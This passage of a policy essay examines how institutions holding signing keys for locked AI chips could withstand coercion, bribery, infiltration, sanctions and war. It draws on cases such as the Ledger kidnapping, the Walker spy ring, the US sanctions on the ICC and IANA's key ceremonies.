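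A holder might also destroy its key on purpose during a pause, since that would be a sure way to prevent its theft. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, one body could turn a two-year pause into a permanent one for every existing chip, a result some people would welcome. Spare keys at other institutions would prevent a single holder from making that decision.

The holder of a standby key should use it every quarter to sign a harmless test message, so that anyone with the public key can check that the standby key still works. Without these tests, nobody would notice the loss of a key that had sat in a safe for six years. By comparison, IANA expects to discover the loss of the root key no later than the next ceremony that needs it, usually within three months.

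## Coercion, bribery and infiltration of staff

Replacing a key does not improve security if someone can get the officers to sign with the new one. An attacker can bribe officers, threaten them or their families, or get an accomplice hired. An officer's own government can also order the officer to sign, and may be able to jail an officer who refuses.

An attacker may want to obtain a signature or prevent one. Suppose any three of seven officers can activate the HSM. Someone who wants chips to run during a pause has to control three officers. Someone who wants to stop the chips, such as an extortionist or a rival whose own chips have no lock, has to keep five away. Raising the quorum to five makes it harder for an attacker to obtain a signature, but three absences are then enough to prevent one.

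### Violence against people who hold keys

The best evidence on violence comes from cryptocurrency, where a private key also gives immediate control of something valuable. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) found 105 physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners in news reports from December 2014 to October 2023. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unclear. Kidnapping was the main crime in 24 cases and murder in six. Knowing a lot about computer security did not protect people, and at least 27 of the victims were professionals or public figures in cryptocurrency. Corrupt police took part in five cases.

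The security company CertiK (2026) verified 52 of these attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. It counted 33 in France, though the French interior minister put the number at 77. Criminals there may have had help from a tax official who allegedly sold the names, addresses and holdings of wealthy owners, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). By early 2026, 25 to 30 percent of attacks worldwide targeted a relative or acquaintance instead of the owner.

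In January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and his partner from their home in central France. They held the two separately and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025) reported that police freed Balland the following night and his partner the day after that. Balland had a hand wound. Hogg (2025) reported in *French military police rescue co-founder of €1.3bn crypto startup Ledger* that Ledger's side had paid part of the ransom, but investigators traced and seized nearly all of that payment.

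Most of these criminals want money that the victim can send alone within minutes, so an officer who needs two colleagues and a guarded HSM to use a key is a much less convenient victim. But the value of idle chips could attract far more capable attackers than the gangs in these reports.

### Bribery

In May 2025 the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-service workers abroad to copy customer records. The records included home addresses and images of identity documents but no passwords or private keys, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers' Disclosure of User Data* (2025). LexisNexis puts the number of people affected at 69,461. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet, and Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and refunds.

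The workers were cheap to bribe. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that they reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* describes a filing alleging that one of them recruited supervisors, photographed up to 200 records a day and sold them for $200 each. Selling 25 records at that price would have earned more than a year's pay.

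Key holders could pay their officers more, but they could not outbid a determined attacker. Bribing three officers with $10 million each would cost far less than leaving a million chips idle for a week.

Requiring officers to report every approach would help more. Suppose an attacker needs three of seven officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of accepting a bribe. If those who refuse stay silent, the attacker can try all seven, and the chance that at least three accept is about one in 270. If the first refusal exposes the plot, the first three officers approached must all accept, and the chance is one in 8,000. The institution must also treat each report as a possible sign of an attack on all its staff. Coinbase had caught and dismissed individual workers in earlier months, but recognised that the cases belonged to a single campaign only when the ransom demand arrived, according to Insurance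 Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025).

Bribing officers to stay away is harder to detect than bribing them to sign, because signing is recorded and witnessed, while an officer paid to stay away can claim to be ill and look like any other absentee.

### Planted employees

Many North Koreans have obtained remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. Most do the work and send their wages home, but some steal. In June 2025 US prosecutors charged four of them with taking more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers. Christina Chapman, an American, kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean workers overseas would appear to be in the United States. Her scheme involved 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

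In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security company that trains other firms' staff to recognise deception, hired an impostor as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the applicant had stolen a real American's identity. The applicant's photograph was an AI-altered stock picture. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's laptop started loading malicious software, and it reported no loss of data.

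An impostor would struggle to pose as an officer, because the officers meet in person. Posing as a contractor, a supplier's employee or a programmer who writes the signing software would be easier, and an impostor in one of those jobs could mislead every officer at once, as the hackers did at Bybit. The key holder should at least meet these people and check their documents in person. Those checks wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an engineer with a real name and a clean record before the engineer applies for the job.

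### John Walker and the two-person rule

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The keys were lists of daily settings for the Navy's cipher machines, and Walker photographed them, so nothing went missing. When he left the Navy in 1976, Jerry Whitworth, a friend he had recruited, continued to supply keys. A Soviet defector later said that the keys had let the Soviets read more than a million messages.

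The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after some 17 years of spying, because his former wife had reported him. The Navy's vetting had not caught him. By his own account, when his security clearance came up for review, he forged the paperwork to show that investigators had approved him. Moving him to new posts didn't stop him either, since he could copy keys at each one.

After the arrests, the US military tightened its rules so that nobody could be alone with its most sensitive key material. Safes got two locks, and no one person could know both combinations. Walker and Whitworth stole keys at different posts, so under this rule each would have needed another accomplice at his own post.

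The United States uses a similar two-person rule for nuclear weapons. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers check that a launch order is genuine by comparing it with codes from a safe that has a separate lock for each of them. They don't decide whether the order is wise. They then turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre normally has to do the same before the missiles launch.

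A two-person rule fails if an attacker can reach both people. In December 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland took hostages at the homes of two Northern Bank officials who had access to the vault at the bank's Belfast headquarters. The officials went to work as usual the next day, and after closing time they let the gang take £26.5 million. The robbery did not require either official to be dishonest. They lived close enough together for one gang to threaten both families on the same night, which is a good reason to choose key holders who live in different countries.

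### Orders from an officer's own government

Spreading officers across countries lets more governments put pressure on at least one of them. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, disappeared on a visit to China, where he was also a vice-minister. Interpol received his resignation while he was in custody, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery.

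International officials have some legal protection. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff from taking instructions from any government, and governments from trying to influence them. A 1946 convention gives staff immunity from legal process for what they say and do in their official work. The immunity belongs to the UN, which can waive it. It also doesn't cover private conduct, so a government can still accuse an official of something unrelated to the job.

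The International Court of Justice considered an official's rights against his own government in the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN body had asked to write a report on human rights. Romania would not let him travel to Geneva and told the UN that he was ill. On 15 December 1989 the court advised that the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protected Mazilu even against Romania. But he could travel only after a revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week later, by which time an officer required to sign every week would have missed more than a hundred sessions.

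Democracies have pressured international staff too. From 1953 to 1986, the United States ran loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN.

Staff on loan have even more reason to obey their governments, which may control their next job, their pension and permission for their families to live abroad. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on experts whose governments paid them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN directly employed the staff of UNSCOM's successor.

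A key holder could hire its officers permanently, house their families near the site, and promise them a pension that their governments couldn't take away. But rival states may want officers on loan, because each trusts only its own people to watch the others. If so, the designers should assume that every officer will obey their government. Under a three-of-seven rule with one officer from each of seven states, any three governments could then obtain a signature and any five could prevent one.

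A new institution would not automatically have the UN's immunities; states would have to grant them by treaty or in an agreement with the host country. The DNS root's officers work without them. One of these officers, writing for APNIC, worries that the US government could keep out all foreign officers, because both signing sites are in the United States.

### Delays, duress signals and drawing lots

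*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) lists coercion and corruption as separate ways to compromise someone who shares control of a key, and suggests that legal penalties can deter corrupt employees. Penalties will do little to stop an officer from obeying someone who is holding their child hostage. To protect against coercion, the institution must ensure that an officer's obedience would not help the attacker. It must also make this publicly known, because a gang that wrongly believes one officer can sign alone may still kidnap that officer.

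A delay before signing gives the police time to act. The HSM could wait three days after officers activate it before signing, which would have no drawback in a broadcast scheme, where messages are predictable. Three days would have been long enough in the Balland case and in a May 2025 case near Paris, where kidnappers cut off a finger of a cryptocurrency millionaire's father, whom police freed after two days (Fortune, 2025). It would have been too short in Malaysia in April 2026, when kidnappers held a South Korean for four days until his family paid.

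The delay is more useful if other officers can cancel the signature before it ends. If any two can cancel, an attacker who controls three officers must also stop three of the other four from cancelling. But two officers could then block a routine weekly signature, which would otherwise take five. The institution could allow this veto only during a pause, when there are no legitimate weekly signatures to block, but two officers could then obstruct the order to end the pause.

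A duress signal is a PIN or phrase that appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. Some cryptocurrency owners use one to open a decoy wallet with a little money in it. A key holder can't offer a convincing decoy, because the attackers could check any signature against the public key. A silent alarm combined with the usual three-day delay would work better, because the attackers would see nothing unusual. But the attackers might know that duress codes exist, and an officer might be too frightened for their family to use one.

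Choosing officers by lot shortly before each session makes an attack harder to prepare. If the institution draws three of its seven officers the evening before, an attacker who already controls three has a one-in-35 chance that all three are picked. But if one of the officers picked can't come, somebody has to choose a substitute, and the attacker may be able to arrange both the absence and the substitute. Replacing officers every few years also gives an attacker less time to cultivate them, but it increases the number of people who know how the site works.

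CertiK recommends code words, regular check-ins and rules about unexpected deliveries, which are cheap ways to help protect families. Guarding their homes is expensive, because posting a guard at each of seven homes day and night would take about 35 people, more than the 30 or so that a broadcast key holder would otherwise need. The guards might be affordable for a one- or two-year pause, when the danger is greatest.

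### Named or secret officers

IANA publishes the names of the DNS root's officers. The officers' main purpose is to convince the internet community that nobody is misusing the key, and people would find it hard to trust anonymous witnesses. The officers are also open about their travel. The one who wrote for APNIC in July 2025 announced a trip to the Virginia site that November.

No attack on a root key officer seems to have become public. This is weak evidence about the risk to staff who hold AI chip keys, because a criminal could not easily make money from the root key. Cryptocurrency is probably a better guide, and publicity has been dangerous there.

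If the officers' names were secret, an institution could fill the posts with its director's friends without outsiders knowing. The names could also leak, as the French tax records apparently did, and a foreign intelligence service would probably find the officers anyway. The participating governments could check the officers' identities in confidence, which would keep the names from ordinary criminals. If the public also had to trust the scheme, the institution could publish the names but conceal home addresses, travel plans and the result of each draw.

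### Forcing three officers to sign, or keeping five away

Suppose the seven officers live in seven countries, and a gang has one week to force three of them to sign. The gang needs people in three countries who can seize the officers' families at about the same time. The three officers then have to cross borders, pass the guards and behave normally in front of colleagues for hours. If even one of them escapes or reports the threat, the institution will cancel the session.

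A gang that only wants to prevent a signature has an easier job. It can threaten all seven officers and needs any five of them to give in. It doesn't have to keep the threats secret, and news of them might even help by frightening the other officers.

The Block's article gives figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for the share of violent theft attempts that led to a payment. The results below use these figures as the chance that an attempt on any one officer succeeds, and assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

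| Chance of success with each officer | All three sign | At least five of seven stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (rate in 2024) | 30% | 58% |
| 49% (2025) | 12% | 21% |
| 26% (2026, to late June) | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The figures in the middle column are probably too high for an ordinary gang, because paying a ransom is much simpler than attending a signing session under duress. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because an officer in hospital or under police protection misses the session even without agreeing to anything, and the institution itself might tell officers not to travel. If each attempt had an 80 percent chance of keeping an officer away, the gang would prevent the session 85 percent of the time.

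A state could be better at forcing a signature because it can use a different method on each of three officers. It could order its own citizen to cooperate, bribe a second officer and threaten only the third. The institution should therefore count how many officers each government could influence by any means, including through its allies.

Preventing one session achieves little if the key holder has eight to ten weeks of authorizations in reserve. The attacker would have to keep five officers away for more than two months, and the institution could appoint replacements in that time. A reserve doesn't protect against a forced signature, which nobody can take back. A key holder with a good reserve can therefore set a higher quorum. With a quorum of five of seven and the 49 percent rate, a gang that had to succeed with all five would have a 2.8 percent chance of forcing a signature instead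 of 12 percent. If each officer can attend 90 percent of the time, ordinary absences would cause about 2.6 percent of sessions to fail, and the reserve would easily cover those.

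## Working through war, sanctions and host-state orders

A government that wants to stop or misuse an authorization key can act against the whole institution instead of its officers. The host state, where the institution has its premises, has the most ways to do this, but a powerful foreign state can also do a lot of damage.

| Action | Who can take it | Effect on a key holder |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the premises | Host state or an invader | The seizing state has unlimited time to attack the HSMs |
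| Issue a court order, perhaps a secret one | Host state | The holder may have to sign, stop signing or surrender the key |
| Freeze payments | Any state whose banks or currency it uses | It can't pay staff or suppliers |
| Ban suppliers from serving it | Any state where its suppliers do business | It loses software, repairs and new HSMs |
| Block travel | Host state or a state on the route | Officers miss sessions |
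| Cut communications | Host state or hackers | Signatures and stop orders arrive late |
| Destroy the site | Any state with missiles or saboteurs | It loses its HSMs and perhaps its staff |

A secret order is hard to guard against because the holder's partners may never hear of it. In 2013 the FBI wanted data on one user of Lavabit, an American email service. It obtained a warrant for the private key that protected every user's connection, and a court forbade the owner, Ladar Levison, to tell anyone. Levison first supplied the key as eleven pages of tiny print. After the court began fining him $5,000 a day, he handed over a usable copy and then closed the company. If holders in several countries each have a share of a key, no single country's courts can get the whole key this way.

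### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has sanctioned 13 of the court's staff, and then the court itself. The 2025 dates below come from JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, and the August 2026 names come from AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

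| Date | Added to the US sanctions list |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two deputy prosecutors and two judges |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| October 2026 | The court itself |

An American who provides services to a listed person risks 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. American companies shunned the French judge Nicolas Guillou from the day he was listed, according to *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026). Newsday reported that Khan's bank accounts were closed and that the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards.

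Banks outside the United States also acted on the sanctions. US law doesn't bind a European bank with no American customers or owners, but Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that such a bank may close a listed person's account anyway to protect its business in America. According to Courthouse News, the account of Khan's former wife was also frozen, because he had sent her a payment for their children.

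On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury put the whole court on its sanctions list. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) explains that this froze any of the court's property in the United States or held by American people or organizations. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the listing also cut the court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies, which have six months to end their dealings with it. The deadline is 7 April 2027.

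The Treasury also issued four general licences, which are standing exemptions. One covers telecommunications and business software, according to *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) adds that this licence has no end date. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper, and the description fits the licence's title. The court may therefore be able to keep its American software after April, but only while the Treasury leaves the exemption in place.

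### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account at the court and had moved to a Swiss provider. It is still unclear who switched the account off. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court. But according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a spokesperson had mentioned a process that led to excluding the official from Microsoft's services.

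In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court and that the court controls its own users' access. One reading that fits all these statements is that Microsoft told the court it could not keep serving Khan, and either Microsoft or the court then disabled his account.

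If a key holder's officers need an account with an outside company before they can sign, that company's lawyers could stop the signing. The holder should be able to complete a signing session without logging in to anything it doesn't own.

### What the court changed

The court confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. By September 2026 it had made the switch, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The court had also arranged emergency banking and health insurance, and paid salaries months in advance.

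The court's evidence systems would be harder to replace. In 2022 it signed a five-year contract with a Chicago company for the software that prosecutors use to review evidence, and a Boston company supplies its evidence store. Herman von Hebel, the court's registrar from 2013, told JusticeInfo that the nationality of suppliers was not discussed in his time.

European suppliers aren't necessarily safer. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with another country's sanctions, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate it promptly for the court. But a bank would usually rather risk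 a European fine than lose its access to dollar payments (IO+, *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty*, 2026). The Dutch government supports the court but can't guarantee that it will have a bank account.

The sanctions on individuals slowed the prosecutors' work but did not stop it. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the court's technology, told JusticeInfo that sanctions on the whole court would bring it to a halt. He has suggested that the US administration may see the court as a pilot for action against other institutions (Anderson, 2026, *US sanctions*). MLex reported in *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* that three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them. The court's 125 member states met in the week of 30 November 2026 to discuss how to delay or soften the measures. Van den Berg (2026) reported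 in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that diplomats expected no agreement on reforms that might satisfy Washington.

A broadcast key holder would be much easier to protect than the court. It needs about 30 staff, a few offline machines and no cloud services. At $150,000 per employee per year, five years' wages would be about $22 million, which the participating states could deposit in advance with banks in several countries and currencies. But the court had 20 months between the first listing and its own, then six months' notice, and it can start a trial late. A key holder might get no notice and would have only ten weeks of authorizations in reserve. It could also expect at least as much hostility, because during a pause it would be keeping some of the world's most valuable companies from using their chips.

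### Requests to cut off one country

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's country domains, such as .ru, from the internet's naming system. It also asked ICANN to help revoke Russian websites' certificates and to shut down the DNS root servers in Russia.

ICANN refused on 2 March, and its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. It had no power to revoke certificates, and independent operators ran the root servers. He also argued that the system works only because everyone trusts ICANN to stay neutral, and that punishing anyone is not part of its mission.

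The refusal is only modest evidence of independence, because Ukraine had no authority over ICANN. An order from the United States, ICANN's host state, would be harder to resist. People with unpaid court judgments against Iran went to American courts to try to seize its domain, .ir, from ICANN. A US appeals court turned them down in 2016, mainly because of the harm to others who relied on the domain, but it did not rule that ICANN was immune.

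A key holder that issues per-chip licences should expect a request like Ukraine's to ICANN in every war, and its host state may be one of the countries at war. It could refuse on principle, as ICANN did. A broadcast key holder could reply that it cannot stop only one country's chips, and nobody could order it to.

Sanctions did part of what Ukraine had asked for. Some Western companies stopped issuing certificates to Russian customers, and others could not accept their payments, so those customers could not renew their websites' certificates as they expired. In March 2022 the Russian government set up its own certificate authority. The main foreign browsers did not trust it, so people had to use a Russian browser or install the government's public key themselves. Later that year Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told its customers to do this. Many other Russian sites kept using free certificates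 from Let's Encrypt, an American nonprofit.

Russia could work around the problem because a browser's user can add a new public key, which the owner of a chip with a hardwired key cannot do. If sanctions stopped a key holder from serving a country, that country would have to break the locks or lose the use of its chips. The law that creates the scheme should therefore permanently exempt authorizations from sanctions, instead of relying on a licence that officials can withdraw.

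### Immunity for premises and archives

An international organisation usually signs a headquarters agreement with its host state. Under a typical agreement, police may not enter the premises without permission from the organisation's head, courts may not seize its property, and no authority may search or take its archives. The UN signed such an agreement with the United States in 1947, and the 1946 convention that protects UN staff also covers its property and archives in other member states.

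A key holder's headquarters agreement with its host state should list the hardware security modules, key shares, backups and reserve authorizations as archives, and rule out any court order to sign or to refrain from signing. But the agreement binds only the host state. For example, the International Criminal Court's agreement with the Netherlands does not protect it from American sanctions.

Immunity has also failed in more direct ways:

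- In November 1979 Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran with their government's approval. They pieced shredded documents back together and published them. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the embassy and its archives, and Iran ignored the ruling.
- In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the UN in New York. The General Assembly had to move the debate to Geneva.
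- In 2009 the US State Department asked its diplomats to collect UN officials' passwords and personal encryption keys, according to a cable that WikiLeaks published the following year.
- In August 2024 the Houthi authorities in Yemen took over the UN human rights office in Sanaa and made local staff hand over documents, vehicles and the keys to the building.

These cases suggest that immunity works as long as the host values its relations with the organisation or its members. It is useful against an ordinary lawsuit or an overzealous police force. In a war or a serious dispute over AI, the key should be safe even if soldiers enter the building, so no single building must ever contain enough of the key to sign an authorization.

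### Data embassies

In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement to create what Estonia calls a data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of ten important databases, including its population, land and business registers, in a data centre that belongs to the Luxembourg government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. The two countries modelled these rules on the protection of ordinary embassies but wrote a separate treaty because it was doubtful that diplomatic law covers a room of servers. Estonia could keep running these databases even if an invader occupied the whole country.

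Ukraine had to move government data abroad in a hurry. Its rules had required much of that data to stay inside the country. Parliament passed a law on cloud services a week before the invasion, and on 12 March 2022 the cabinet allowed state bodies to keep their registers abroad while martial law lasted. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland and had moved about ten petabytes by that summer, including land and tax records. According to Microsoft, which also hosted Ukrainian data, an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre.

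Ukraine's copies had weaker legal protection than Estonia's. They were mainly in commercial data centres under ordinary contracts, so they depended on the goodwill of American companies and the governments that regulate them. Keeping copies abroad also didn't prevent a cyberattack in December 2024 from taking dozens of the Justice Ministry's registers offline, some for weeks.

A key share is tiny, and a small hardware security module would fit in a diplomatic bag, which the receiving state may not open. But a key holder should make its arrangements in peacetime, because many people handle a backup that leaves the country during an invasion.

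### Signing during a war

Suppose a key holder sets up sites in five states, each with a 1 percent chance per year of seizing its site. If every site has a complete copy of the key, the chance that some government captures it is 4.9 percent a year. If each site has one share and any three can sign, a captor needs three sites, and the chance that three are seized in a year is about one in 100,000. Losing three sites would also leave the key holder with too few to sign. The real risk of losing three is higher because one war can involve several of the hosts, so no alliance should be able to occupy, bomb or sanction three of the sites.

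The officers at each site should live in the country where the site is located, so that no signature depends on an open border. If the sites use FROST, they could send the first-round messages for many weeks of signing in advance, while communications are good. In wartime, each site would then need only the list of participants before sending its reply. The sites would also need spare sets of first-round messages in case one of them dropped out partway through a signing.

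A broadcast authorization is easy to deliver even if the networks fail, because an ECDSA signature is 128 hexadecimal characters, which someone could read out by telephone or radio in a couple of minutes. The satellite links that Petrie suggests as a fallback can fail too. An hour before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network across Europe. A key holder should use several routes, including couriers.

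Per-chip licences are much less suited to wartime, because each chip in Petrie's 2025 design needs a new licence after every restart. If couriers took two days to carry the nonces out and the licences back, a data centre would lose two days' work after every power cut.

A state that seized a site during a pause would also look for the reserve authorizations. The holder could encrypt them and divide the decryption key among institutions in five other states, so that any three together could open the reserve. It could then store copies of the encrypted file anywhere. Embassies of neutral states would be reasonable places to keep the pieces of the key, because diplomatic law protects an embassy even during armed conflict. The institutions would need clear instructions not to open the reserve after a stop order.

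HSMs count as encryption equipment under the export controls of the United States, the European Union and many other states, and American rules can also cover foreign-made devices with enough American parts. A key holder that waits until a device fails might not be allowed to buy another. Each site should therefore keep tested spares from manufacturers in at least two jurisdictions, along with copies of the firmware. The spares must start up without a manufacturer's activation code, because sanctions could stop the manufacturer from sending one.

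### Who takes over

International institutions have survived occupation before, but they did not have to act every week. Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, and about two months later the president and registrar of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, moved from The Hague to Geneva. The judges did not meet again until 1945.

A key holder's successor needs its own key or share before a crisis, because a holder can't pass on a key that has been destroyed. The founding treaty would have to name the successors in order and define when one takes over. A holder's failure to sign authorizations isn't enough to show that it is disabled, because it may be refusing on purpose. Each holder could report every day that it is still operating, in a message signed with a key that chips don't accept. If a holder's messages stopped for two weeks and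 most of the other holders agreed that it was disabled, its successor would take over.

The treaty should also void instructions from anyone in captivity. In May 1940 the Dutch government, in exile in London, issued a comparable decree. It took title to foreign assets belonging to people in the occupied Netherlands, so that the Germans could not force the owners to sign them away. Courts in New York upheld the decree. Chips can't apply such a rule, however, so it would not help if the captors had enough working keys.

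### Why a state might attack a signer

Suppose a state has 200,000 AI chips without locks, its rivals have two million with locks, and all three key holders must sign each authorization. The state has 9 percent of the combined computing power. If it destroys one holder's keys, the rivals' chips stop when the last authorization runs out, and the state then has 100 percent of the computing power that still works, perhaps without needing to attack the rivals themselves.

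The rivals can see this danger, so they have a reason to hide unlocked chips of their own or to prepare a way around the locks. Either precaution against an attack on a signer would make a pause less effective. It would also make such an attack more attractive, because the rivals would have less to lose from it.

Requiring fewer of the holders to sign reduces what an attacker gains by disabling some of them. In the table, an attacker tries to disable every holder for longer than the reserve lasts, with an assumed 30 percent chance of success against each. A state that wants to end a pause has an assumed 10 percent chance of capturing each holder's key in working order.

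| Rule | Holders an attacker must disable | Chance that chips stop | Chance of a wrongful signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-of-three | 1 | 66% | 0.1% |
| Three-of-five | 3 | 16% | 0.9% |
| Two-of-five | 4 | 3% | 8% |

Three-of-five looks like the best of these. The attacker must also strike in at least three countries, which could bring all of them into the war. A reserve of eight to ten weeks would keep the chips running for two months after the attack, so a state planning a short war would gain nothing from it.

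Letting a majority extend the current authorization, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would also keep the chips running after the loss of a holder. But if two of three holders could sign whenever the third was disabled, a state that wanted to end a pause could bomb whichever holder was most determined to maintain it. A standby holder avoids this by supplying the missing signature, so the number required stays the same. The standby should be in a country that the likely attackers can't easily influence, or they might attack the original holder to have a more compliant one replace it.

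Deterrence depends on identifying the attacker. Aarne and Petrie assume that if states can detect attacks on such a system, they can deter them through retaliation. That is plausible for a missile strike, but a hacker or saboteur might leave little evidence. Placing holders inside the major powers would help, since an attack on a holder would then be an attack on a nuclear-armed state's territory. But each of those powers could seize the holder it hosts.

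To reduce the number of unlocked chips, Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, chips and data centres. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating, and suggest taking apart a random sample of new chips. Inspectors who examined one in every 1,000 new chips would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one tampered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and would almost certainly pick one if there were 10,000. Sampling at the factory would miss chips that a state altered after delivery.

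None of this would make a major power comfortable relying on foreign signatures for its military's chips in wartime. Such a power would probably try to remove the locks as soon as a serious war began, whether or not anyone had attacked a signer. With thousands of security blocks on every chip, removing them could take a long time, so a state that expected a war would have reason to start before it began.

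## Which existing bodies could do the job

Nobody signs authorizations for AI chips today, but several international bodies already manage keys that rival states rely on. They mostly use those keys to vouch for data or for other organisations' keys, and a day's delay in signing rarely stops anything. The table compares seven of these bodies on operations alone. It omits independence from militaries because all seven are civilian.

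| Body | Who has to approve a signature | How often it signs | Sites | Legal immunity | Record under pressure | What it would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANA, for the DNS root | Three of seven outside officers | Quarterly | Two, both in the United States | No | Met its deadlines in 2020 by suspending its quorum | Sites abroad and legal protection |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for passports | Not published | About every three months | Montreal, Singapore, Amsterdam | Yes | Hackers entered its network in 2016 | A published quorum and guarded vaults |
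| World Health Organization (WHO), for health records | Not published | When a country joins or changes its keys | Geneva headquarters | Yes | Lost a major funder in 2026 | Nearly everything |
| Nuclear test ban organization (CTBTO), for monitoring data | Probably several operators | When a station needs a new certificate | Vienna, with stations worldwide | Yes, in some host states | Russian stations went silent in 2019 | A second signing site |
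| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for safeguards data | Keys are inside the equipment | Continuously, by machine | Vienna, Toronto, Tokyo | Yes | Iran removed cameras in 2022 | Central signing |
| SWIFT, for bank messages | Two security officers at each customer | Continuously, by machine | Netherlands, Switzerland, United States | No | Cut off banks because of sanctions | Legal protection |
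| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Ordinary banking controls | Daily payments | Basel, Hong Kong, Mexico City | Yes | Obeyed a coerced order in 1939 | A signing operation |

### The DNS root operator

IANA comes closest to what AI chips would need. It already has outside officers, offline HSMs and annual audits, and it has held key ceremonies for 16 years. It must also be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and it must abandon a new key if its couriers lose track of a backup between sites. Monthly sessions for AI chips would require three times as many ceremonies as it normally holds, which seems manageable.

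ICANN's legal position is much weaker. It is an ordinary California nonprofit and both sites are in the United States, so a single American court order could cover every copy of the key. ICANN would find such an order much harder to refuse than Ukraine's request in 2022. Dividing a new key among sites in three or more countries would solve much of this problem.

ICANN's bylaws also forbid it to act outside its mission, which is to coordinate the internet's names and addresses. It would have to change those bylaws before taking on AI chips. It could more easily share its procedures, which are already public, and perhaps lend some experienced staff.

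### The passport directory

An electronic passport contains data that the issuing country has signed. A border officer abroad needs that country's public key to check the signature, and ICAO, a United Nations agency, runs a shared directory of these keys. The directory had 107 participants at the end of 2025, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). They included the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran, so states in open conflict can share an institution of this kind if it is useful to all of them.

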